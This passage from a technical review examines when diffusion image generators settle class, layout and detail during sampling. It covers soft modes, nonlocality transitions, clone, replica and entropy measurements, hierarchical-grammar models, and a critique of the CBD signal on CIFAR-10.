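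The result does not refute the theory either. A probability of 90 per cent corresponds to a difference in squared distance of about 4.4σ², so the theory predicts commitment at the edge of the layer. If the band were redrawn using each step's own noise level, most commitments would fall just inside or just outside it, depending on the multiple of σ² chosen. The two branches also touch at the tip, but the derivation requires them to be separate. A fairer test would check whether committing trajectories are closer to the edge of the layer than all the others at the same step.

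### Soft modes

In the 2026 paper on pattern formation, Ambrogioni starts from the network instead of the data. A convolutional network computes each pixel's update from a limited neighbourhood and applies the same rule everywhere. Near a uniform grey image, such a rule makes each wave of light and dark grow or shrink independently. The first pattern to become unstable must therefore be a wave, not a particular training image.

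The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and a denoiser that uses only a patch of n pixels around each pixel. With α² + σ² = 1, a faint wave of spatial frequency k grows at the rate

λ(k) = 1/2 − 1/σ² + (α²/σ⁴) Σ cos(k·u)

where the sum runs over the n positions u in the patch, measured from its centre. Where λ is negative, the wave dies away. The sum is largest for a uniform shift in brightness (k = 0), so the broadest patterns lose stability first. For a 5 by 5 patch at the moment when λ(0) reaches zero, the formula gives a decay rate of 0.003 for a wave 80 pixels long and 0.27 for one 8 pixels long. These slowly decaying long waves are the soft modes. As they soften, the correlation length grows, which is the distance over which pixels tend to resemble one another.

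Setting λ(0) = 0 gives α⁴ + 2nα² = 1. This is the condition Raya and Ambrogioni found for the points −1 and +1, with an added factor of n. In Ambrogioni's schedule, α² = e^(−t), so large t comes early in generation. The 5 by 5 denoiser becomes unstable at t ≈ 3.9. The exact score of an 80 by 80 picture combines the evidence from all 6,400 pixels, and by the same formula it becomes unstable at t ≈ 9.5. The data and the possible outcomes are the same in both cases, so the critical moment depends on how much of the picture the network uses.

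Ambrogioni simulated a richer version on an 80 by 80 grid, adding eight random patches to the uniform black and white ones. Long waves softened and the correlation length rose quickly near t = log 26 ≈ 3.26, the reference value marked on the plots. That value leaves out a term, and the exact result for uniform patches is 3.91. Neither is an exact threshold for the mixed set. Random fluctuations should delay the instability, which would shift it in the observed direction, but the match with 3.26 does not precisely confirm the theory.

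A companion simulation shows more clearly that a generator can choose between two outcomes without soft modes. Ambrogioni used the exact score for two opposite striped patterns. The sampler still had to choose between them, and the midpoint still became unstable, but the long waves did not visibly soften and the estimated correlation length stayed roughly constant.

The most quantitative test concerns the size of the regions that form. When the sampler passes the critical moment quickly, distant parts of the picture have little time to align. Kibble and Zurek's theory, first developed for cosmology and materials, predicts that the initial correlation length scales as the crossing speed to the power −1/4. At three slow speeds it predicted lengths of 9.02, 11.34 and 16.04 pixels, and the simulations gave 9.02, 10.09 and 15.64. These runs crossed the critical point at least 10,000 times more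 slowly than the ordinary sampler, with noise 25,000 times weaker. Raising the noise a hundredfold at the fastest of these speeds cut the measured length to 6.10 pixels, while the prediction stayed at 9.02. Ambrogioni states that the theory has not been shown to hold for ordinary generation.

The evidence from trained networks is qualitative. Ambrogioni trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel clothing pictures, with every pixel turned black or white. The long waves softened as coherent shapes began to form. A version trained on the original grey pictures behaved similarly. Ambrogioni also followed eight runs of a single class in EDM2, a much larger model trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. EDM2's noise schedule weakens every response at high noise, but long waves weakened more than short ones when structure appeared.

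There is no independent prediction of the critical noise level in EDM2. Ambrogioni places it where the estimated correlation length is greatest, but notes that this peak does not prove that any wave has become unstable. The estimate assumes that waves behave independently, which may not be true once a picture contains objects. Neither network fully meets the theory's assumptions. The small one treats the edges of the picture differently from the centre, and EDM2 includes attention layers that link distant regions. A shirt and its negative are also not equally likely, even after the clothing pictures are turned black and white. Ambrogioni expects instabilities to take a different form in models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a compressed representation of the picture.

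### When a local patch is not enough

Zhang and colleagues ask when a denoiser needs distant parts of the picture. Let A be a small patch, B a ring around it, and C everything else. Once the snout and eyes of a dog are clear, the rest of the picture may add nothing useful about its nose. The conditional mutual information I(A:C | B) measures how much C still reveals about A when B is already known. Zhang and colleagues model it as

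I(A:C | B) ≈ I₀ exp(−distance/ξ)

where the distance is the one between A and C, and ξ is the Markov length. They restate a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025): if ξ stays bounded below some noise level, a local denoiser can recover the clean distribution from there. The radius it needs is proportional to that bound and grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels. If ξ becomes infinite at some noise level, the guarantee fails there, and Zhang and colleagues call this a nonlocality transition. The rigorous results on when ξ diverges apply to discrete spins, not to continuous pictures.

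Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A transformer divides the picture into tokens, which here cover 16 by 16 pixels each, and exchanges information between them through attention. Without retraining the models, they limited each image token's attention to tokens within a radius r. The restricted models are only approximately local, because information can still travel further over several layers.

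They first compare scores at each time t, where t = 1 is the noisy end. The conditioning gap is how much the score changes when they remove the class label or prompt. The locality gap is how much it changes when they limit attention. They also test finished pictures. In one test, as Achilli and colleagues did with magnets, they add noise to a clean picture up to time t, run the reverse process (here without a label) and check the class of the result. In another, they provide the label, or global attention, only during a limited window. The timings for DiT-XL were as follows.

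| Test | Class choice | Nonlocality |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score gap | t ≈ 0.2 | t ≈ 0.2 |
| Class changes after noising and denoising | t ≈ 0.5 | approaches 0.5 as r grows |
| Best placement of a limited window | about 0.4 to 0.5 | about 0.2 to 0.6 |

The two times are close within each test. The windows in the last row are 0.1 and 0.4 wide, and their centres are only about 0.05 apart, less than the experiment can resolve. The times differ more between tests, with the score gaps peaking near 0.2 and the class changes occurring near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DiT-XL uses the label and distant context at low noise, when they are no longer necessary. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the two score gaps and the class changes all occur close to t = 1.

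Part of the agreement may come from the methods, because both score gaps are changes in the denoised estimate multiplied by the same function of the noise level, which moves their peaks closer together. The peak also depends on the choice of units. In the two-point model with α = 1, the average conditioning gap peaks at s ≈ 0.82 when expressed as a change in predicted noise and at s ≈ 1.23 when expressed as a change in score. A score gap therefore need not peak at the moment of commitment, and the discrepancy in DiT-XL need not mean that the model is doing unnecessary work.

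The window experiment has a more serious problem. Outside the window of global attention, Zhang and colleagues used a denoiser that was local and was not given the label. Moving the window therefore moved the label and the global attention together, and the label alone could explain why the best position was near 0.4. They also show pictures made with the label present throughout, in which global attention between 0.2 and 0.7 gave a more coherent dog than global attention outside that interval. This comparison avoids the problem with the label, but it consists of example pictures at one broad window and does not show when the transition happens.

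Another of their results suggests that the locality gap mostly reflects something other than class. On noised training pictures in DiT-XL, adding the label changed the gap by only about 0.01. If the local denoiser failed mainly because it could not identify the class, giving every token the label should have reduced the gap substantially. The missing information may instead concern the layout, such as where the dog's head is. Layout and class could be separate choices that settle at similar times.

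The agreement in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is hard to interpret because so much of the noise range lies near t = 1. In this flow-matching model, the noise level σ is 11 times as large at t = 0.99 as at t = 0.9, so two transitions that both look close to 1 could occur at very different noise levels. Zhang and colleagues predict that stronger models will have earlier windows, but their two models also differ in noise schedule and image size (512 pixels across versus 256), and either difference could move the window. They acknowledge that two models cannot establish a general rule, that they have no proof the transitions must coincide, and that they could not measure the width of the window.

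### What could tell the accounts apart

In all three accounts, susceptibility depends on how much variation remains among the clean images compatible with the state. Near a caustic, two branches account for most of that variation. Soft modes appear when much of it lies in broad patterns of light and dark. Distant context matters when far-apart pixels still vary together. A peak in sensitivity at intermediate noise therefore fits all three.

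The explanations differ over where and when the peak should occur. Ambrogioni's black and white pictures show how far apart the times can be. At s = 2 for the whole 80 by 80 picture, 97 per cent of clone pairs agree on the colour. A 5 by 5 patch has one-sixteenth of that separation, s = 0.125, and its log-odds average only 0.03. A local denoiser without a label would still produce something close to grey, and the noise would have to fall by another factor of 16 before a single patch reached s = 2. In this example, distant context remains necessary long after the colour of the whole picture is largely settled. The same calculation explains why the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues' local denoisers approach the global threshold as the radius grows.

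Local rules can also produce several separate patterns in one picture. With local attention at every step, DiT-XL generated small dogs that merged into one another, each about the size of the attention radius. Ambrogioni's patch model forms separate black and white regions, which later grow. In both cases, nearby pixels fit a single pattern but the picture as a whole does not yet. A rising correlation length may therefore mark when structure starts to form within regions, rather than when the class of the whole picture is determined.

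Existing evidence separates soft modes from class choice in Ambrogioni's striped example, but it does not separate any of the accounts in a large trained generator. The papers use different measures, and only some of their tests record when the final class becomes predictable. Researchers could test whether the accounts differ by shuffling the pixels of every training picture in the same way. Shuffling leaves all distances between pictures unchanged, so with an exact score the class odds and the caustic would keep their timing, while long waves and local neighbourhoods would lose their meaning. A transformer trained on shuffled pictures might learn a different score, so researchers would first have to check that it still generates each class correctly. If it did, and the class still settled at the same noise level while the locality gap moved, class choice and the locality transition would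 be separate events.

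## How is commitment measured, and which features are fixed first?

To compare these explanations on one model, researchers need to measure when the class of its output settles. The most direct way is to run the sampler to the end and compare the finished pictures. Estimating how much the noisy states of two classes overlap at each moment takes less computation. Researchers have used both methods to measure when individual features settle, as well as whole classes.

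### Tests that compare finished pictures

In the cloning test of Biroli and colleagues, the share of clone pairs that end in the same class, over many starting noises, is the agreement rate A(t) for copies made at time t. If a state has probability q of finishing in one of two classes, its clones agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging over states gives, for two Gaussian clusters,

A(t) = ½ ∫ (G₊² + G₋²) / (G₊ + G₋) dy

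where y is the position along the line between the cluster centres, and G₊ and G₋ are the bell curves that the two noised clusters form there.

Clones of pure noise agree half the time only because there are two classes. With a thousand equally common classes, as in ImageNet, they agree only 0.1 per cent of the time. A state that is equally likely to become either of two dog breeds scores 50 per cent, even if it is certain to become a dog. The average also hides differences between states. An agreement rate of 90 per cent could mean that every state has a 95 per cent chance of one class, or that 80 per cent of states have committed completely and the rest are equally likely to become either class. Distinguishing these cases requires more than two clones per state, though ten or twenty are enough.

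The noise-and-return test, which Zhang and colleagues applied to DiT-XL, adds noise to a finished picture and then denoises it. Because it doesn't start from pure noise, the experimenter can skip the first part of every run. If the score is exact, the original and the returned picture are independent draws from the clean pictures compatible with the same noisy state, just as two clones are, so the share of pictures that keep their class equals A(t). With a trained model, that share can differ from A(t) because the originals are real photographs and the clones are generated. For example, a model that generates too few volcanoes will turn too many noised volcanoes into something else.

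In a replica test, two runs influence each other up to a chosen step and then continue separately. In *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) built this test into the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2. They started two runs from the same noise with small opposite disturbances and let the image tokens of each run attend to those of the other, with a coupling strength g between 0 and 1. At the release step they set g to zero, and each run finished with its own noise. They measured the similarity of the two final images using features from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and repeated this for different release steps. Similarity rose from one plateau to a higher one as the release came later. They defined the commitment time as the midpoint of a sigmoid fitted to this rise.

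With 32 pairs of runs and 100 sampler steps, counted from pure noise, the midpoint was step 63.6 (95 per cent interval 50.0 to 96.6) at coupling strength g = 0.1 and step 44.2 (35.6 to 58.8) at g = 1. Albrychiewicz and colleagues conclude that stronger coupling makes commitment earlier. The midpoints fit that conclusion, but the intervals at all six strengths overlap.

Releasing the replicas later also leaves less fresh noise to separate them and gives the coupling longer to pull them together. The replica midpoint therefore partly reflects how fast the coupling works, whereas cloning isolates the effect of the fresh noise because clones are identical when they part. Both replicas also receive the same class label, so the test measures when a run chooses among pictures of one class but cannot show when a free run chooses its class.

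### Turning agreement into a time

The two-point model illustrates how to calculate a commitment time from clone counts, and how much the result depends on the experimenter's choices. Let the points ±μ have length ‖μ‖ = 10 and the schedule shrink the data as α = e^(−t). Suppose experimenters clone 500 states at each of four times. On average, they find 302 agreeing pairs at t = 3.00, 388 at t = 2.31, 451 at t = 1.91 and 483 at t = 1.63. If they regard the class as settled when 90 per cent of pairs agree, they need 450 agreeing pairs, and interpolation gives t ≈ 1.91. The standard error of the count is about 7 pairs, or 0.05 in t.

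At that moment, one class has a probability above 95 per cent in about 70 per cent of the states, while 9 per cent of the states still have log-odds between −1 and 1. The commitment time describes the population, and individual runs commit before or after it.

Other reasonable choices give different times. The table's last two columns convert each time to two common noise schedules, linear and cosine, and show how much of the sampler's run is complete by then.

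| Choice | t | Noise level σ/α | Run completed, linear | Run completed, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% of clone pairs agree | 2.31 | 10.0 | 33% | 6% |
| 90% agree | 1.91 | 6.7 | 39% | 9% |
| 95% agree | 1.71 | 5.5 | 42% | 12% |
| 90% agree, classifier wrong 5% of the time | 1.36 | 3.8 | 48% | 17% |
| 90% keep their class after noising and a deterministic return | 2.06 | 7.8 | 36% | 8% |

Classifier errors matter more than one might expect. If a classifier mislabels each finished picture with probability e, independently, the measured agreement A′ satisfies

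2A′ − 1 = (1 − 2e)² (2A − 1)

At e = 5 per cent, the measured agreement A′ cannot exceed 90.5 per cent, even for clean pictures. A threshold of 90 per cent therefore makes the measured time much later, and A′ never reaches a threshold of 95 per cent. Experimenters can correct for this by measuring agreement at very low noise, then setting the threshold relative to that ceiling.

The sampler also changes the result. Cloning gives no information under a deterministic sampler, but the noise-and-return test still works because the noise the experimenter adds still varies. In the two-point model, a deterministic return ends on whichever side of the midpoint the noise has left the picture. The picture therefore keeps its class in 84 per cent of cases at the noise level where 78 per cent of clone pairs agree. Clone pairs agree less often because they receive fresh noise on the way back.

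The largest discrepancies in the table come from how time is measured. An event at the same noise level occurs a third of the way through generation on the linear schedule but 6 per cent of the way through on the cosine schedule. Comparing a result such as "the class settles at step 300 of 1,000" with one from another model therefore requires converting both steps to noise levels.

### Statistics of two populations

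Class-conditional entropy measures how uncertain the class Z remains once the noisy state X_t is known. With γ_k for the probability of class k given the state,

H(Z | X_t) = −E[Σ_k γ_k log γ_k]

For two equally common classes, the entropy of the class given the current state falls from one bit in pure noise to zero when every state identifies its class. Entropy and clone agreement are averages over the same probabilities, so with an exact score they must be consistent. In the two-point model, the entropy reaches half a bit at s ≈ 1.02, where 78 per cent of clone pairs agree.

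*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* estimates γ_k, which a trained image model does not output, without finishing any clones. The method runs the sampler for one class, starting with even odds between that class and its rival. At every step, both versions of the denoiser, one per class, predict the next state. The method then adds the step's log-likelihood ratio to the running log-odds, shifting them toward the class whose prediction is nearer to the actual next state. It repeats this for trajectories of the other class and averages the resulting entropies.

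Two approximations make the method practical. When the program compares one ImageNet class with the other 999, it uses the network without a label to represent those 999. It also weights the two sides equally, because a class with a share of one in a thousand would otherwise contribute almost nothing. In a test on artificial mixtures of 200 clusters, equal weighting caused the largest error, but this error shrank as the number of dimensions grew and did not shift the time of the entropy collapse. On EDM2-XS, a small ImageNet model, equal weighting changed the shape of the curve but hardly moved it.

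The entropy estimate takes little compute for small models. A curve for EDM2-XS from 300 trajectories of 64 steps takes about a minute on one consumer graphics card. A curve from 400 trajectories on a data-centre card takes about half an hour with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four hours with the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Cloning 300 states in pairs at 20 noise levels would require several times as many network evaluations as the entropy estimate at the same number of steps, and would also need a classifier for the results.

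The entropy estimate relies on the accuracy of the network, whereas cloning records what the sampler does, errors included. The estimate adds up the log-likelihood ratio from every step, so a small systematic error in either denoiser accumulates. The log-odds could then grow even if the finished pictures do not differ in the way their labels indicate. The paper supports its curves with denoised estimates from the same runs, in which the relevant features become visible at about the time the entropy falls. This comparison is made by eye, and clone tests on the same models would be a stronger check.

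The paper usually plots entropy production, the rate at which the entropy changes, and treats its peak as a marker of speciation. It presents the entropy and its rate as equally valid measures, but only the rate depends on the choice of time axis. In the two-point model with α = 1, the entropy reaches half a bit at σ ≈ 0.98‖μ‖ on any time axis, while the rate peaks at σ ≈ 0.65‖μ‖ if the axis is σ and at σ ≈ 0.81‖μ‖ if it is log σ. A peak is still useful for comparing two classes on the same axis.

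Cross-fluctuations require even less computation, because they use no network at all. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, add noise to real examples of two classes and compare the statistical shape of the two groups at each noise level. In the second-order version, they compute a covariance matrix for each class, C₁ and C₂, and take the similarity

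M = |⟨C₁, C₂⟩| / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖)

where ⟨C₁, C₂⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. M lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that the matrices have the same shape. Higher-order versions compare skewness and finer properties. One pass through the noising process gives the whole curve, and repeating it for many pairs of classes yields a tree that shows which classes merge first.

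The transitions in this method are sharp because Ramachandran and colleagues set M to 1 when the sizes of the two classes' fluctuations differ by less than a threshold ε. They take the first step where this happens as the moment of merging. They state that ε dictates the jump in M, and they distinguish this jump from a phase transition in the traditional sense. A different ε would give a different merging time, much as a different agreement threshold does for clones.

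More fundamentally, the second-order statistic can miss a choice entirely. The points +μ and −μ have identical covariance matrices at every noise level, so M equals 1 throughout, even though the clones go from even odds to complete agreement. The same happens with two clusters that share a centre and differ only in width, because their covariance matrices are proportional. *The Entropic Signature* tests such a pair, and the class entropy detects it. Whether cross-fluctuations agree with outcome tests therefore depends on how the classes differ.

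In one application, Ramachandran and colleagues use a standard test of normality to estimate when noised data become indistinguishable from pure noise, and start the sampler at the noise level where the data first pass. This cut the number of steps by 30 per cent for DiT-XL/2 and 40 per cent for two smaller models. The change in FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, was within the margin of error, so the skipped steps evidently contribute little to quality. The result does not show when the class is fixed, because FID does not measure which class any run would have reached, and a normality test with more samples would detect structure at higher noise.

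### Why class can change suddenly while details change gradually

The measurements so far concern one choice at a time, but a picture involves many, and they may not all behave alike. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) uses an artificial grammar to explain the difference between class and detail. The grammar is a tree with a class, such as "leopard", at the top. The class splits into s parts, such as head and paws, and each part splits into s smaller parts, until only visible symbols remain after L levels. Every level has an alphabet of v symbols, and each symbol can take m equivalent forms at the level below. These forms are chosen at random when the grammar is set up, and no two symbols share a form.

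The grammar permits only a fraction f = m/v^(s−1) of all possible combinations of parts, and this redundancy is what protects the class from noise. If noise obscures one eye of a leopard, the other eye and the nose still indicate what it must be. Suppose the noise leaves an average confidence p in the correct value of each visible symbol. Combining the s symbols that belong to one parent gives a confidence p′ in the parent:

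p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)]

This formula averages over random grammars and ignores fluctuations. Applying it once per level leads from the visible symbols to the class. In the main example, v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, so f = ¼. Starting from p = 0.35, confidence rises at every level and reaches 97 per cent after ten levels. Starting from p = 0.25, it falls at every level and ends at 3 per cent, which is chance among 32 classes. The threshold is p ≈ 0.29, so a small change in the noise around it decides whether the class survives. This change becomes more abrupt as the tree grows deeper.

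The divide exists only if sf is less than 1. In a grammar that permits more combinations, neighbouring symbols carry too little information about one another to correct errors, and in a deep tree any noise destroys the class.

A visible symbol behaves differently because it has its own noisy evidence, which weakens gradually. At noise levels just beyond the divide, a run retains no information about the original class but may keep individual symbols from it, which then become part of a member of a new class. Low-level features can therefore survive longer than the class, so some of them may be fixed before the class during generation.

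To look for this pattern in photographs, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart ran the noise-and-return test on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, using a diffusion model given no class label. They passed each original and its returned version through ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and compared the activations layer by layer. Early layers respond to local features, while the final outputs, or logits, represent the class. At low noise, the logits remained similar while the early layers changed. Around the middle of the noise range, the similarity of the logits dropped sharply, and beyond that point the early layers were the most similar. ResNets, another family of classifiers, produced the same pattern. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, the arms of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

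How sharp the drop looks may depend partly on the statistic plotted. The published curve shows the most common similarity among the 10,000 pictures at each noise level, rather than the average. If some pictures keep their class and others lose it, the most common value can jump from high to low when the second group outnumbers the first, even if the proportions change gradually. Plotting the share of pictures that keep their class at each noise level would show how abrupt the change is.

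The low-level features that survive heavy noise are not necessarily small. The early layers of a classifier respond to colour as well as to edges, and broad areas of colour are among the last things that noise hides. Sclocchi and colleagues present the surviving features as evidence against the observation that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, reported in the 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel that introduced the test. The butterfly that inherits its colours from a leopard is consistent with either description. The inherited paws and ears are harder to explain by colour alone, but they are selected examples.

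### Changes that occur together

A follow-up study looks at which parts of a picture change together. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, reasoned that when a feature high in the tree changes, all the visible symbols below it tend to change as a block. They repeat the noise-and-return test many times for each original, record how much every position changes, and compute the correlation C_ij between the changes at positions i and j. The ratio

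χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii

then measures the typical size of the blocks. In the artificial grammar, the blocks grow towards the noise level where the class is lost and shrink again beyond it.

For photographs, they divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid and described each patch by its features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With 344 originals and 128 returns for each, χ peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of the noising time, or 30 to 40 per cent of the way through generation. They identify this peak with the loss of the class, which the earlier study had placed near the middle of the time range. Both used ImageNet models without labels at 256 by 256 pixels, but the later paper averages the similarity of the logits instead of taking its most common value. This could account for some of the gap in timing, and any difference in noise schedule would add to it.

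The same test works for text, with words hidden instead of noise added. Sclocchi and colleagues hid part of a Wikipedia passage and had a model fill in the missing tokens (words or pieces of words). Correlated changes extended furthest, over 7 to 8 tokens, when about 60 per cent of the passage was hidden. In their example, an account of a battle in Korea is still about the same battle with 30 per cent hidden, but becomes an account of an excavation with 90 per cent hidden. They did not classify the passages by topic, so the peak shows when blocks of words change together but does not establish when the subject of a text is settled.

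A peak in χ at intermediate noise rules out a random field with spatially correlated values but no separate classes, because the correlated changes in such a field keep growing until the picture is pure noise. But a peak does not prove that the data form a hierarchy, since many unrelated classes with no shared parts can also produce one. When a run returns to a different class, every patch changes at once, and this shared variation is greatest when about half the runs keep their class. Independent variation within each class then makes χ peak there too. The survival of parts from the old class after the change is better evidence for a hierarchy, because unrelated classes share no parts.

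### Coarse layout and fine detail

The replica test gives separate times for coarse and fine structure. Albrychiewicz and colleagues measure how much the two replicas' finished pictures differ at low resolution and how much they differ in the detail that the low-resolution versions leave out, then fit a sigmoid to each measure. At medium and strong coupling, the replicas had to stay coupled for 39 to 41 more steps (out of 100) to end with similar detail than to end with a similar layout.

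This gap is large and far more stable across coupling strengths than the overall commitment time. It partly reflects what pixel comparisons measure. A small shift in an animal's position barely changes a low-resolution picture but moves every whisker, so two nearly identical pictures can count as different in their fine detail. The result is good evidence that the exact pixels settle late, but weaker evidence of when a recognisable small feature, such as the presence of whiskers, is decided. Albrychiewicz and colleagues note that the two times depend on where they draw the line between coarse and fine.

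Albrychiewicz and colleagues attribute the gap between layout and detail to the way attention carries broad patterns between tokens, and they predicted that strong coupling would eliminate it both inside the network and in the finished pictures. The prediction held only inside the network. Without coupling, the main directions of difference between the replicas had lost more of their energy than the minor ones by the commitment time, chiefly in the last five or so of the 28 layers. A coupling of 0.3 was enough to remove most of that contrast. In the finished pictures, the gap of about 40 steps remained even at the strongest coupling, so the contrast inside the network cannot explain why layout is still fixed before detail there. They suggest that the many sampler steps and the final decoding into pixels create a delay of their own.

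### Separate windows for separate attributes

Class entropy can measure when a single attribute is fixed if the two "classes" are prompts that differ only in that attribute. In *The Entropic Signature*, Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives either "A wooden chair" or the same prompt with an addition. Blue walls and a black-and-white style separate from the plain chair early, at high noise. A window in the room separates later, and a cat later still. Denoised estimates from the same runs show the same order. With prompts for a sports car and for a portrait of an orange cat, snow and black-and-white rendering also separate early, a neighbouring building fairly early, and a hat or a small cat late.

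The size of the change may explain most of this order. The distance between two alternatives sets the noise level at which the choice settles, and every pixel contributes to that distance. A difference confined to a quarter of the picture gives half the distance of an equally strong difference across the whole picture, so it settles at half the noise level. Turning a picture black and white changes nearly all of it, while adding a cat on a chair changes only a small part. On this account, the cat settles late because it is small, and it would settle much earlier if the prompt asked for a close-up. The same argument applies to Li and Chen's sequence of choices, where distances between groups determine the order, whether or not the groups correspond to levels of meaning.

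Classes differ in their timing too. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* compares individual ImageNet classes with all the others in EDM2-XS. Most entropy curves have a single peak in a common range of noise levels, but the tiger shark separates from other classes at higher noise and over a wider range, and the paintbrush at much lower noise. The paper suggests that classes like the shark are recognisable from their coarse appearance, whereas classes like the paintbrush depend on fine structure. A window measured for ImageNet as a whole is therefore an average that may fit neither class. The order of decisions is also harder to see when they overlap, because the entropy for all thousand classes adds them together without showing which is under way.

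The choice of prompt can also distort the measurement. In one set of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the requested cat did not appear, so the curve labelled "cat" measured some other difference between the two groups. An addition to the prompt can change more than its own subject. If asking for a window also makes the room brighter, the two groups will separate when the brightness settles, possibly well before any window appears. The researchers checked by hand that the model followed the prompts they chose, so the orderly sequence comes from cases where it did. Stable Diffusion XL, which follows prompts more closely, gave smoother curves for the wooden chair and the same general order from coarse to fine.

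## Can a signal from a single run predict a sensitive window?

Clone tests and class entropy describe a population of runs. To time an intervention in one picture, a program would need a signal from that picture's own run. Several papers propose such signals. Sakamoto and Sakamoto tested theirs by disturbing runs at different moments and checking whether the signal ranked those moments by how much each disturbance changed the finished picture.

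### The Critical Boundary Detector

According to their caustic theory, the sampler's update should swing round when the state crosses a boundary between two outcomes. Let v_t(x) be the network's output at state x (a score, a noise estimate or a velocity), and let u_t(x) = v_t(x)/‖v_t(x)‖ be its direction. The Critical Boundary Detector (CBD) measures how fast this direction changes as the state moves:

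CBD(x, t) = ‖∇ₓ u_t(x)‖_F

Here ∇ₓu_t is the table of derivatives of every component of u with respect to every component of x, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels across, the table has over nine million entries. Sakamoto and Sakamoto therefore estimate CBD by shifting the state in N random directions z_k:

CBD² ≈ (1/N) Σ_k ‖[u_t(x + δz_k) − u_t(x)] / δ‖²

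They set δ to between 0.001 and 0.1 times the noise level. Their cheaper version, the trajectory-adapted directional estimate (TAD), shifts the state both ways along a single random direction z:

TAD = ‖u_t(x + hz) − u_t(x − hz)‖ / 2h

This takes two network calls. One draw of z is enough if many directions contribute about equally to CBD. If a single direction dominates, as it might at a boundary between two outcomes, the result depends on how much of z lies along that direction, and half of all draws give less than about two-thirds of the true value. The single-draw estimate is therefore noisiest where the theory predicts the clearest signal.

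CBD also rises when there is nothing to choose. Suppose that only one clean image y is possible. The update then points along the line between x and αy, which is about σ√D long in a picture of D numbers, and the definition gives

CBD = √(D − 1) / ‖x − αy‖ ≈ 1/σ

The same sideways shift changes the direction of a short line more than that of a long one, so CBD grows steadily as the noise falls. CBD will therefore correlate with anything else that changes steadily during a run.

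### The "pseudo-online" algorithm

Sakamoto and Sakamoto argue that a trajectory's outcome settles slightly after it crosses a boundary, and that boundaries are sharpest at low noise. Their algorithm looks for states that seem stable now but would seem unstable if the noise were almost gone:

1. Run the sampler to the end and save every state x_i with its time t_i.
2. Compute A_i, the TAD of x_i at its own time.
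3. Give the network the same x_i, labelled with a fixed low-noise time, and compute the TAD again. Call this B_i.
4. Take the ratio R_i = A_i / B_i and smooth it along the run.
5. Rescale the smoothed ratio so that its lowest value in the run is 0 and its highest is 1, then subtract it from 1.

A high final value means the update direction is stable at the state's own noise level but not at the low noise level. The program can't compute these values during a first run, because the rescaling and smoothing both use later states. It has to finish a baseline run, compute the signal, then restart from the same noise and intervene during the second run.

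Computing the two TADs takes four network calls per state, so a 250-step run needs about 1,000 calls beyond the original 250, or about 2,000 if the user tries three low-noise times, as Sakamoto and Sakamoto did on CIFAR-10. With the same 1,000 calls, the user could instead restart the run from eight evenly spaced points and see directly what a disturbance does at each.

Step 3 also gives the network early states that are almost pure noise under a low-noise label, although in training that label came only with nearly clean images. Dividing by B_i would nearly cancel the 1/σ trend if the score were exact and only one image were possible, but with a trained network B_i is unconstrained early in the run.

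### Re-noising tests on CIFAR-10

For each seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), Sakamoto and Sakamoto saved a 250-step baseline run of a public CIFAR-10 model. They added noise of size 0.35σ_t to a saved state, finished the run from there, and compared the final image with the baseline image using pixel distance and LPIPS. LPIPS is computed from neural-network features and is meant to track how different two images look.

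Their main result compares the signal with LPIPS step by step. Over five seeds, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, ranged from 0.849 to 0.966 and averaged 0.928. A second analysis, also over five seeds, grouped the steps into windows of 15, with 24 disturbances in each. The signal's Pearson correlation averaged 0.69 with pixel distance and 0.70 with LPIPS. The Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two quantities rank the windows, averaged 0.91 with pixel distance and 0.89 with LPIPS.

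For seeds 0, 1 and 2, which appear in both analyses, the signal's correlations with LPIPS were 0.908, 0.966 and 0.849 step by step, but 0.651, 0.743 and 0.777 by window. Averaging over windows normally reduces random scatter and raises a correlation, so the two analyses probably processed the signal differently. The lower, windowed figures are the safer guide to the ratio the algorithm computes.

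The paper also gives p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰ for the step-by-step correlations. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance, and these p-values assume 250 independent observations. Neighbouring steps of a run are nearly the same state, so the run contains far fewer independent observations than steps. Two quantities can produce p-values this small just because both rise. For example, the numbers from 1 to 250 and their squares have a correlation of 0.968 and, by the same formula, a p-value near 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

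Another problem is that the added noise was proportional to σ_t, so early states received much more of it than late ones. In the usual linear schedule for this model, the average σ_t over the last ten steps is about 7 per cent of the average over the first fifteen. In one run, the average pixel change in the last window was 9 per cent of that in the first (3.33 against 35.68). The picture therefore changed slightly more per unit of added noise at the end than at the beginning. LPIPS fell further, from 0.165 to 0.0053, but it is built from squared differences, so it falls more than proportionally as changes get smaller.

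Measuring the dose in noise units is legitimate, as the two-point model showed, but here it is part of the reason the curve declines throughout the run. Step number may therefore predict the effect as well as CBD does. If the effect fell from each window to the next, step number alone would have a Spearman correlation of 1 in absolute value, higher than CBD's 0.89 to 0.91. Sakamoto and Sakamoto report neither this comparison nor a control with no added noise, which would show how much the pictures differ when the sampler only draws new random numbers.

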